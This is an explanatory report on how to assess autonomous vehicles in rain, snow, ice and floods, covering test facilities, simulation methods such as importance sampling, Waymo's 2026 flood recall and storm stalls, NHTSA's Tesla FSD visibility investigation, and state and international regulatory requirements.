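Artificial rain also differs from real rain in ways that are not apparent from the facility's settings. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the European research project ROADVIEW. CARISSMA's outdoor rain field produced 31.2 mm an hour when set to 50, and the French platform PAVIN produced 139 when set to 175.

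Xia and colleagues measured the rainfall themselves at 45 points beneath three nozzles at another facility. At the "drizzle" setting, the average rainfall was between 6.4 and 15.8 mm an hour, depending on which line a car would take through the spray. Most of that range counts as heavy rain in PAS 1883.

The spray also contained too many small, slow drops. Drop size affects how rain scatters light, so a wetter setting is not always a harder test. Xia and colleagues describe an experiment by Montalban and colleagues in which a lidar received fewer points from a target as the rain grew heavier, but the number partly recovered at 120 mm an hour, where the nozzle arrangement was different. *LIBRE* (2020), which compared lidars in a 200-metre chamber, reports that a lidar detected the artificial rain as separate "rain pillars".

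Xia and colleagues judged how realistic the spray was by comparing its drops with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of real rain. They also compared the lidar points from a dummy 20 metres away with 728 recordings made in real rain. Both sets of real data stop at 20 mm an hour, so the comparisons don't show whether a hall producing 98 mm an hour resembles a violent storm.

These differences will matter more if safety ratings start to depend on tests in artificial weather. According to CINEA's *ROADVIEW*, the project's researchers have driven an automated vehicle through simulated heavy rain on a German track and hope their work will help bring bad weather into the testing of new cars. Without a common way to measure the spray, the same car could pass at one site and fail at another with the same nominal rainfall.

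### Low-grip tracks

Tyres on ice, water and snow are difficult to model, even in simulations that use a lot of computing power, according to *Experimental investigation of a maneuver selection algorithm for vehicles* (2022). Testing on a frozen track avoids this problem because it uses real tyres on real ice. It also keeps any slides away from public traffic. Waymo says it uses closed courses for extreme situations such as losing traction on ice.

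*An Objective Assessment of the Utility of a Driving Simulator* (2018) describes two manoeuvres that human drivers performed at 45 km/h (28 mph) and that a robotaxi could repeat. In the first, the driver changed lanes from packed snow across polished ice and back on to packed snow. In the second, the driver slalomed around eight cones, 25 metres apart, on packed snow. A robotaxi that completed both without hitting a cone would show that it can steer on packed snow and cope with a sudden change of grip.

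The company should record the friction coefficient on every run. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) cites a value of 0.28 for snowy roads, but the coefficient on packed snow can be as low as 0.2. From 30 mph, a car needs 33 metres to brake to a stop at 0.28 and 46 metres at 0.2. A car that stops in time on the track could therefore hit something on a slicker street.

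A test's result also depends on whether the car knows about the ice in advance. In *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021), a simulated car on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 could not slow down as hard as its emergency braking system requested. It avoided the collision because the developers had given it the friction value, so it started braking 44 metres before the collision point instead of 34. A robotaxi gets no such warning of black ice, so some track runs should include ice that is missing from its map.

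### Replaying drives and simulating snow

Simulation is best suited to testing driving decisions, because engineers can repeat one situation thousands of times with small changes. When engineers replay a recorded drive, new software may brake earlier than the original car did, but the recorded driver behind will not react. They have to replace that driver with a model, and in snow they also have to simulate realistically how that driver's car slides.

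Some simulators leave out the sensors. Fadaie (2019), in *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry*, noted that Waymo's simulator, which had covered 5 billion miles by then, did not include perception. Such a simulator can test whether the car yields to a cyclist it has detected, but not whether it would detect the cyclist in a snowstorm.

Other simulations show snow without modelling it in any detail. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has no snow surface, so *VLM-CASE* (2026) covered the simulated road with an image of snow and slush and set the friction coefficient to 0.2. This is a reasonable way to test how a car behaves at that level of friction, but it provides no evidence that 0.2 is the right value for a particular street.

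### Importance sampling

Even a perfect simulator would spend most of its running time on routine driving if dangerous situations were as rare in it as they are on the road. Importance sampling solves this by simulating dangerous situations more often and giving each of their results less weight.

Let p(x) be the real probability of meeting situation x on a given mile, and c(x) the chance that the car crashes in it. The crash rate per mile is the sum over all situations:

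crash rate = Σ p(x) × c(x)

Now let q(x) be the probability with which the tester draws situation x. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

crash rate = Σ q(x) × c(x) × [p(x) ÷ q(x)]

This is the average result of tests drawn with probability q(x), provided that each crash counts as p(x) ÷ q(x) crashes. After n simulated miles, the estimate is therefore:

estimated crash rate = (sum of p(x) ÷ q(x) over all the crashes) ÷ n

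The estimate is correct on average only if q(x) is above zero for every situation in which the car could really crash.

Suppose a car in Minneapolis meets black ice at a busy junction once in a million miles and has an injury crash in 20% of those encounters. The true rate of these crashes is then 0.2 per million miles. A simulator that sampled black ice at its real frequency would need about 500 million miles to produce 100 such crashes, enough to estimate the rate with a typical error of 10%.

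The tester instead puts black ice into half of the simulated miles. Each black-ice crash then has a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.000002. In 1,000 simulated miles, the car meets black ice about 500 times and crashes about 100 times. The estimate is 100 × 0.000002 ÷ 1,000, which is again 0.2 crashes per million miles. The typical error is still about 10%, but the test takes 1,000 miles instead of 500 million.

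These 1,000 miles provide almost no evidence about other crashes. If the car also has 0.67 injury crashes per million ordinary miles, it will almost certainly have none in the 500 or so simulated miles without ice. Importance sampling therefore saves time only on dangers the tester already knows to look for.

The real probability of black ice, p(x), comes from outside the simulator, and any error in it directly affects the estimated crash rate. This table applies different values of p(x) to the same 1,000 simulated miles and 100 crashes.

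| Assumed frequency of black ice at a busy junction | Weight of each crash | Estimated injury crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once in 10 million miles | 0.0000002 | 0.02 |
| Once in 1 million miles | 0.000002 | 0.2 |
| Once in 100,000 miles | 0.00002 | 2 |
| Once in 10,000 miles | 0.0002 | 20 |

In the last row, black ice alone would put the cars far above the human benchmark of 3.77, but in the first row it would hardly matter. More simulation would not help the assessor choose between the rows.

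Only measurements on real streets can show how often cars meet a rare hazard. Suppose a company's supervised cars drive a million miles in Minneapolis and meet black ice at a busy junction three times, and each encounter has a 20% chance of a crash in simulation. Even if the simulator is perfect, three encounters are so few that the 95% interval for the crash rate runs from 0.12 to 1.75 per million miles. If the simulated tyres have too much grip, the 20% figure is also too low, and that error multiplies with the error in the encounter rate.

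### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling is harder in traffic, where dozens of drivers each make a new choice several times a second. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a simulated driver should do something dangerous (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). At the selected moments, one nearby driver was more likely than a real driver to make a risky move, such as cutting in, while the others behaved as people normally do.

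Each run's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all the drivers' moves. If people cut in at a particular moment once in 10,000 times, and the simulated driver does it once in 10, that move divides the run's weight by 1,000.

Reinforcement learning trains a network through trial and reward. It worked badly here at first because nearly every moment in traffic is harmless and gives the network no useful information. Feng and colleagues call their method dense because it removes the harmless moments from the training data and joins the rest. In one comparison, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

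A simulated car driving 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in normal traffic and about once in 310 in the trained traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in normal traffic and 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source ADS, among virtual vehicles on two closed tracks in Michigan. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 at Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban track. They calculated that they would have needed 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively, in normal traffic.

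The study varied the behaviour of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather. Its estimates are correct on average for the traffic conditions it modelled, but because those conditions never included ice, q(x) was zero for every crash that ice might cause. Feng and colleagues write that others could extend the method to weather by collecting large-scale data from real driving, but a fleet that has stayed in mild places does not have such data for snow.

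In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a two-part safety assessment on this method and used it to test a newer version of Autoware. In the first part, which is similar to a driving-licence test, the software passed 6 of 14 scenarios. In the second, it drove about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity and crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware is research software, so these results are not a guide to how a commercial robotaxi would perform.

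The laps also revealed faults that nobody had listed in advance. For example, the car got stuck in a small roundabout only when an entering vehicle was in a particular position. The developers fixed this fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

The assessment covered daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather on roads with speed limits up to 30 mph. For the laps, Liu and colleagues gave the software the true positions of other road users instead of sensor data, so a pass would not have shown that the car could detect anyone in snow.

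Some of the scenarios would also need redesigning for winter. In one left-turn case, the car had to decelerate at more than 4.3 metres per second squared to avoid a crash. On packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, no car can decelerate at more than about 2 metres per second squared. Liu and colleagues sensibly left out cases in which a crash was unavoidable, but a winter version that followed the same rule would leave out this case too. Starting the scenario several seconds earlier would be better, because it would show whether the car slows down before the danger appears.

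### Waymo's generated weather

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated camera images and lidar data for driving scenes (Waymo, 2026). It is adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large collection of videos and creates interactive three-dimensional environments. Engineers can change a scene's weather or time of day with a written instruction.

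Waymo's simulated examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a snow-covered street lined with palm trees, a tornado, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Its fleet has never observed some of these situations. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have detected in the same place. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because it starts from real footage. A company could use it to build test scenes from Minneapolis drivers' videos of ploughed streets before sending any cars there.

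A video shows what snow looks like but does not measure how slippery it is. It also contains no lidar returns, so the model has to infer them. Engineers can count how many of a thousand generated snowstorms end in a crash, but they need separate data on how often each kind of storm occurs to turn that count into a real-world crash rate.

Generative models sometimes change more than the weather. Wang and colleagues, who built the GSRAIN rain simulator, asked a general-purpose image model to add rain to street scenes and change nothing else. The model put an umbrella over a pedestrian in the left camera's view but not in the others. If a car reacted badly to that scene, engineers could not tell whether the rain or the mismatch between camera views had caused the reaction.

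Simulating a hazard does not ensure that the cars can handle it. Waymo issued its flooding recall three months after publishing a simulated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac. The simulated water may have looked different from real water, or engineers may not yet have used such scenes to test the software in cars on the road.

### Checking a simulator against real miles

To check a simulator, the assessor chooses a condition in which the cars have driven real miles, asks the company to use it to predict the results of those drives, and compares the predictions with the actual results. The company should make its predictions before it sees the results, and the simulator must not have been tuned on those drives.

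Suppose the simulator predicts 40 takeovers in 100,000 miles of rain, and the real cars have 50. The ratio of real to predicted takeovers is 1.25. The 95% interval for a count of 50 runs from 37 to 66, so the true ratio could be from 0.93 to 1.65. The simulator may be accurate, or it may miss up to two-fifths of the takeovers. A cautious assessor would multiply its predictions for similar rain by 1.65.

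A simulator that makes pedestrians too easy to detect and roads too slippery might still predict the right number of crashes, because the two errors can cancel out. The assessor should therefore also compare simulated and real values for the distance at which the car first detects an object, its braking distance and its position in the lane. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, ROADVIEW has recorded sensor data in clear weather, rain, fog and snow for building models of sensor noise. Such data can also help to test these models if the developers set some of it aside when building them.

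The real data used to check a simulator must be separate from the data used to tune it. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, very close to the 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. But the researchers had used the same data to set how often the simulated drivers stopped paying attention. The match shows that the tuning worked, but not that the simulator could predict crashes in another city or season. Michigan's crashes presumably include many on snow and ice, so the simulator may be reproducing some winter skids as lapses of attention.

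A simulator that has been checked only against results from dry cities can be badly wrong about snow without anyone noticing. Suppose two copies of a simulator differ only in the friction coefficient of packed snow, which is 0.1 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Both make the same predictions for Phoenix, where the snow setting is never used, so real results from Phoenix fit both equally well. In simulated Minneapolis, a car braking from 30 mph needs 92 metres to stop in the first copy and 31 in the second. If a pedestrian steps out 50 metres ahead, the car hits the pedestrian in the first copy and can stop in time in the second. Running more simulations with either copy would not show which is right.

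A simulator may be wrong about how snow appears in lidar data, how often ploughs leave ridges and how other drivers' cars slide. Comparing one simulated snowstorm with another cannot show whether the simulator is right about any of these, because both may contain the same mistake.

A modest number of supervised miles in real snow can show how accurate a simulator is in similar snow. If 50,000 miles produced about 45 problems, that would be enough to measure the simulator's error to within about 30%. Waymo has probably already driven enough in snow to compare its simulator's results with real driving. An assessor should ask to see that comparison, with separate results for falling snow, packed snow and ice.

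### Events too rare or dangerous to wait for

Developers reply that they cannot wait for some events to happen on the road. Waymo describes its generated scenes as events that are "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality", and says it uses simulation to prepare for events like the once-in-a-century snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025. A fleet could not gather enough data on snow there by waiting for it, and a test of how a robotaxi responds to a child on an icy street should not put a real child in its path.

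This is a good reason to simulate such events, and even an imperfect simulator can be useful. When a simulated car crashes, engineers can try to reproduce the failure on a frozen track, with a dummy in place of the child. In their track tests, Liu and colleagues mounted a dummy child on a robotic platform low enough for a car to drive over. If the car avoids a crash in simulation, that is weaker evidence, because the simulator may have made the road less slippery or the child easier to detect than in reality.

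The argument does not apply to ordinary winter weather, because a company that wants to carry passengers in ordinary snow can test its vehicles in it.

A very rare event often combines conditions that are each common somewhere. Snow in New Orleans may come once in a century, but Michigan has snow every winter, and Waymo can map the streets of New Orleans on any dry day. It can measure detection and braking in Michigan, then combine those results with the New Orleans street map in simulation. It would still have to guess how other drivers would behave, since few people in New Orleans have much practice driving on snow.

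## Checking that the vehicle recognises weather it has not been tested in

A company that has never tested its cars in freezing rain or floodwater usually says they will not drive in it, because such conditions are outside their operational design domain (ODD). That is itself a safety claim. For it to hold, the company has to forecast these conditions in time to keep its cars off the road. If the forecast is wrong, a car that is already out has to detect the conditions before driving into them, then stop somewhere safe.

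A good crash record in ordinary weather doesn't show that a car would recognise black ice, because the car can drive well on dry streets for years without that ability being tested. Waymo (2022) wrote that its system needs to identify the weather it is operating in, much as it needs to perceive other road users. An assessor should therefore ask for test results on recognising weather, just as they would for detecting pedestrians.

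### The risk that remains after a company excludes a condition

Excluding a condition from the ODD reduces how often the cars meet it, but seldom to zero. The remaining risk is:

residual crash rate = encounters per million miles × chance that the car misses the condition × chance that a miss causes harm

Suppose a company does not allow its cars to drive on flooded streets in a city that often has flash floods. If it ignored forecasts, its cars would encounter impassable water ten times per million miles. Pausing service for forecast storms avoids 80% of those encounters, leaving two. The cars fail to recognise the water in 10% of the remaining encounters, and 10% of those failures cause a serious injury or death. The result is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles.

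The cars recognise the water in the other 1.8 encounters and stop, which has its own risk. If another vehicle hits the stopped car and seriously injures someone in 0.5% of those cases, that adds 0.009, for a total of 0.029. This is well below the human benchmark of 0.21 for all serious-injury crashes, but nearly three times Waymo's current rate of 0.01. In this example, weather that the cars are never supposed to drive in would cause more serious injuries than all their other driving.

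These inputs are invented, so it helps to see how the total changes with each of them.

| Assumption | Encounters per million miles | Chance of a miss | Crashes from misses | Crashes from stops | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 2 | 10% | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| Pauses avoid only 60% of encounters | 4 | 10% | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.058 |
| Unforecast floods are harder to detect | 2 | 50% | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
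| The cars never miss a flood | 2 | 0% | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The third row is the most worrying because it is realistic. Forecasts are likely to miss a sudden cloudburst after dark, and darkness and spray also make the water harder to detect. A company that measured its detection rate in forecast storms, or in daylight, would use 10% in the formula when the figure for the cars still on the road is closer to 50%.

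The company can't use its cars' own logs to measure how often the cars miss a flood, because a car that fails to recognise a flood does not log it. The assessor needs an independent record of where the water was, such as operators' notes, street water gauges or reports from road crews.

Floods are too rare in ordinary driving to show how reliably the cars recognise them. If the cars respond correctly to 29 floods in a row, the assessor can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 10%. Showing that they miss fewer than 1% takes 299 floods. At two encounters per million miles, the cars would have to drive about 15 million driverless miles to meet 29 floods and about 150 million to meet 299. The company therefore has to look for flooded streets with an operator at the wheel, or flood a test track.

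False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. Suppose a car meets 1,000 harmless puddles for every street flooded too deeply to cross. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the puddles will stop the car unnecessarily ten times for every real flood. Engineers will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive, so an assessor should ask for its miss rate as well as its false-alarm rate.

### The San Antonio flood and the recall

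On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove in. Claims Journal reported that the water swept the car into a creek.

The car detected the floodwater but carried on. In the residual-risk formula, an assessor should count an encounter as a miss whenever the car carries on, regardless of what its sensors detected. A company that reported only how often its cars detected floodwater would have counted this encounter as a success.

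Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. It left the field for the cause blank. One possible reason is that the developers made the cars less likely to come to a full stop on fast roads because doing so risks a rear-end collision.

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days after the flood. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles capable of driverless operation, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. The affected systems date back to 17 March 2022, so the fault may have been present for up to four years before the flood revealed it.

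By Jang's estimate, the fleet drove 116 million miles without a driver between June 2025 and April 2026 alone. San Antonio gets little snow or ice, and it is about 80 miles from Austin, where Waymo has its lowest injury-crash rate. The cars met a rare condition in the kind of place where they had done most of their driving, and their earlier driving had not shown that they would handle it badly.

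The average over all those miles also hid how common the problem could be in one city. Another empty Waymo car had become stranded in San Antonio floodwater earlier in April, according to Texas Public Radio (2026). CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that Waymo had launched its service there only in late February. Suppose it had 40 cars there, each driving 100 miles a day for 50 days. Two flood incidents in those 200,000 miles would be a rate of 10 per million. If they were the only two in 116 million miles, the rate for the whole fleet would be below 0.02 per million, less than one five-hundredth as high.

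### An interim remedy that depended on forecasts

On the day of the flood, Waymo applied an interim remedy to every car, using weather-based controls and map changes to stop them from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. The recall report shows that Waymo narrowed the ODD in this way while it was still developing the final remedy, whereas Engadget and others have described a software update that addressed the problem.

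Narrowing the ODD was a sensible first step, since the company could do it within hours. But it did not change how the cars responded to floodwater, and it relied on knowing in advance where and when streets would flood. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area on 20 April. If the warnings were issued before the car reached the water, stricter weather controls could have kept it off that road.

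A month later, on 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell in Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). An empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert. Waymo told the newspaper that these alerts are only one of the inputs to its weather monitoring, but the other inputs did not keep the car out of the water.

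The storm also affected cars carrying passengers. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the newspaper, spent two and a half hours on a ride that normally takes 20 minutes, and her car got stuck three times.

1. The car tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
2. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stood there for 5 to 10 minutes before getting out by itself.
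3. Under a bridge, it took the lane with deeper water while other traffic moved more easily in the next one. An agent had to reverse it out again.

Her account covers a single trip, but each part of the claim failed during it. The forecast came too late, the car entered water without slowing down, and when it tried to stop safely it ended up in a flood. After the first flood, the company had good reason to expect more on nearby streets, yet the car drove into two more.

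The recall concerned higher-speed roads. If the Atlanta streets had lower speed limits, the interim restrictions may not have covered them. A company that fixes a fault only for the circumstances of the first accident can leave the same fault in place elsewhere.

Weather forecasts cannot predict a flood from a burst water main, so better weather monitoring would not help. Safety then depends on the car detecting the water and stopping. The newspaper asked Waymo how its cars would respond to such a flood, and Waymo did not answer.

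### Whether Waymo has a final remedy

In a letter of 11 May 2026, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended recall report. It is unclear whether Waymo has filed one.

Waymo has since changed more than its weather limits. It restarted passenger service in San Antonio in September, five months after the flood. CultureMap San Antonio reported that by then the company had made its alerts respond faster to changing weather and had updated its software to detect floodwater better and route around it. A spokesperson said the company had also audited flood-prone areas, according to KSAT's *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (2026). In October, Waymo opened the service to everyone in the city and added its new Ojai vehicles (KSAT, *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio*,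 2026).

These changes address both forecasting and detection, which is more than the interim remedy did. Waymo has not published how often the updated cars recognise floodwater or how often they stop for harmless puddles, so outsiders can judge the changes only by how the cars perform in future storms.

### Cars that stop in the way

The next big storm reached San Francisco on 18 November, and this time Waymo was expecting it. The company tracked the storm for hours, reduced the number of cars on the road and kept in touch with emergency managers, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Downtown San Francisco had 2.31 inches of rain, the most for that date since 1918 and close to its average for all of November. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. The mayor said at least five of its cars stopped on flooded streets.

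Some autonomous vehicles have blocked traffic on flooded roads. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, described a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and took up one of the few passable lanes. CBS News reported another disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. A car carrying a passenger stopped at a flooded junction, and staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move it remotely to the right-hand lane.

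It is not clear in every case whether these cars recognised the water and stopped before entering it, or drove in and stalled. The car on Oak Street seems to have recognised it. That was a much better outcome for its occupants than the one in San Antonio, but the stop was not safe for an ambulance trying to use the last open lane.

A minimal risk condition is the state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue driving. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith argues that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard for what counts. His example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes. Without a minimum standard, a company can describe almost any halt as reaching a minimal risk condition, so an assessor should ask where the cars stop and how long they stay there.

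The power cut also shows that a single event can leave many cars needing help at once. It affected nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests came in at the same time that Waymo could not keep up, Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

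Requests for help can quickly exceed what the staff can handle. Suppose ten people answer requests and each request takes two minutes, so together they can handle 300 an hour. On an ordinary day the fleet makes 60 requests an hour and nobody waits long, but in a storm it makes 600. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that asks for help then will wait an hour. If the cars wait in traffic lanes, they also slow down any crew the company sends to move them.

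Storms flood streets, bring down trees and cut power, so a company should have enough remote staff for the worst hour of a storm rather than the average hour of the year. An assessor could ask for a drill in which a large share of the fleet requests help within ten minutes, and measure how long the last car waits.

### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so the human driver has to take over when it fails. The system has to detect when it can no longer perceive the road properly and warn the driver in time. Federal investigators have been examining whether it does.

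NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. By the time it finished the first stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that were impairing its cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each one the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

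Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and it introduced software to detect when the cameras were not working well. This is difficult because if glare hides the car in front, the model that detects cars may treat the image like one of an empty road. The software has to detect the poor view from other signs, such as low contrast.

The vehicle also has to recognise unfamiliar weather quickly. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 mph on a dry road and dust hides a stationary vehicle until it is 100 metres away. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, the car needs 52 metres to brake to a stop, so braking has to begin within 1.8 seconds. If an attentive driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a warning, the system has 0.3 seconds to recognise the problem and alert them. A warning would be far more useful when the car enters the dust than when the obstacle appears.

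Tesla started work on an update to this software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Even in those three, a different warning would not necessarily have prevented the crash.

The count of nine crashes, for a system in an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that six more crashes may be related.

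In March, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. It now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's opening document (2026). On 2 July the agency sent Tesla 24 further questions, with answers due by 12 August (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*). The investigation appears to still be open.

The questions NHTSA put to Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) would also be a good starting point for assessing a robotaxi. NHTSA asked how many times Tesla's software correctly recognised poor visibility, how many times it missed it and how many false alarms it raised. It asked how many training and test examples there were with fog, glare and dust. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise that its view has become obscured, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. Finally, it asked what Tesla had done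 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had caused more misses.

Even if Tesla answered everything, NHTSA could not use the mileage figures it requested to calculate a crash rate per mile in fog, because it asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by weather.

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the alert that warns drivers of degraded performance from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why. It also asked whether several public statements were accurate, including a Tesla post that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes that post may see no reason to take over when snow hides the road.

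Tesla would presumably reply that drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary, whether or not the system warns them. Drivers do have that duty, which is why these nine crashes cannot provide a failure rate for an ADS. But a company that wants to remove the driver cannot rely on a driver to intervene. If a robotaxi fails to recognise that dust has blinded its cameras, its passengers cannot take the wheel, and remote staff could not respond in 1.8 seconds.

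### Deciding when to pause

Pausing service before a storm avoids most of these problems, because a car in a depot cannot drive into a flood or block a lane. On 23 November, five days after its cars had stalled, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms and unusually high tides. The city had asked residents to avoid unnecessary travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). In a blog post quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Waymo said it was helping to keep routes clear for emergency crews.

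A pause that begins during the storm protects much less than one that begins before it. Suppose the average car needs 10 minutes to finish its trip and 20 minutes to reach a depot. If the water rises 15 minutes after the first sign of trouble, most of the fleet will still be on the streets. The company could reduce the danger by choosing closer parking places on high ground in advance.

Pausing service earlier means pausing more often for storms that never cause a flood. The National Weather Service issues a flash flood watch when conditions favour flooding, and a warning when flooding is imminent or happening. Waymo paused its Bay Area service for a warning on 25 December 2025, according to Futurism's *Christmas Break*. Suppose a city has 20 warnings and 60 watches a year. Pausing for six hours at each warning would stop service for 120 hours, or 1.4% of the year, while pausing for 12 hours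 at each watch would stop it for 720 hours, or 8%. Pausing at watches would probably keep vehicles off the road during some floods that arrive before any warning, but it would also leave riders without the service on many days when the streets stay passable.

Pauses also deprive the company of evidence about driving in storms, but it can gather such evidence without putting passengers in a flood. It can send out a few cars with trained operators, who keep out of deep water and note each flooded street. The flood detector can run on the sensor data without controlling the car, and engineers can compare its results with the operators' notes. Waymo has already run cars without riders in San Antonio, in May and again for a few weeks before the September reopening.

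For each storm, the company should also record when it decided to pause, when the first street flooded, how many cars were still out, how many entered water or stopped in a traffic lane, and how long each one stayed there. An assessor could use these records to estimate the encounter rate in the residual-risk formula and check whether it falls from one storm to the next.

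## Checking the evidence against what regulators require

Colorado's 2017 law on automated driving requires only that a company's cars be able to obey every traffic law that applies to them. The company does not have to test them in snow before they carry passengers in Denver. Some other governments require more. An assessor should check whether each set of rules requires a developer to provide evidence from the weather in which its vehicles will operate, or only to declare the vehicles' limits.

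| Rules | Evidence from the weather in service | What the developer must declare or certify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona | Not required | The vehicle can obey traffic law and will reach a minimal risk condition if its ADS fails |
| Texas | Not required | Much the same |
| Colorado | Not required | Nothing in advance, if the vehicle can obey traffic law |
| US federal rules | Not required | The vehicle meets federal equipment standards |
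| California, cars | Test miles "throughout" the ODD, with no minimum for any kind of weather | Weather limits, how the car recognises them and how it responds |
| California, trucks | Test miles "in all conditions" of intended use, with no minimum for each | The same as for cars |
| European Union | Tests and analysis covering the declared ODD | The ODD and the vehicle's response at its limits |
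| United Nations (draft) | An audited safety case and tests covering the declared ODD | The same as in the European Union |

### States that accept a declaration

A 2021 Arizona law requires a company that wants to run driverless cars to give the state a written statement and a plan for dealing with police and emergency services. The statement covers the two points in the table, as well as registration and insurance. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, Texas bases its new permit on similar statements and can suspend or restrict a company whose vehicles endanger the public.

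A company that had never tested on ice could sign either statement in good faith if it planned to keep its cars off icy roads. Neither state requires the company to show how its cars would recognise ice. The Texas permit became compulsory just over five weeks after a Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, but requiring it earlier would probably have made no difference, because the company did not yet know about the fault.

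Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas told Axios that certification should continue after a service opens and cover how vehicles respond to new conditions. For weather, that could mean reviewing a company's permit after its first ice storm.

Colorado largely let Waymo decide how quickly to launch. Chuang reported in August that Waymo had set the boundaries of its Denver service area itself.

Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none of them tests how an ADS drives in snow. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet these standards, and NHTSA does not approve vehicles before they go on sale. The agency collects crash reports and can order recalls, but only after the vehicles are on the road.

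### California's test miles

California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A robotaxi company needs separate permits for supervised tests, driverless tests and public service.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to complete 50,000 supervised miles "on public roads throughout the operational design domain" (ODD) before applying for the second permit, which allows driverless testing. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires 50,000 driverless miles in the intended ODD before the manufacturer applies for the third, which allows deployment. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) puts the total at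 100,000 miles for cars and 1,000,000 for heavy trucks.

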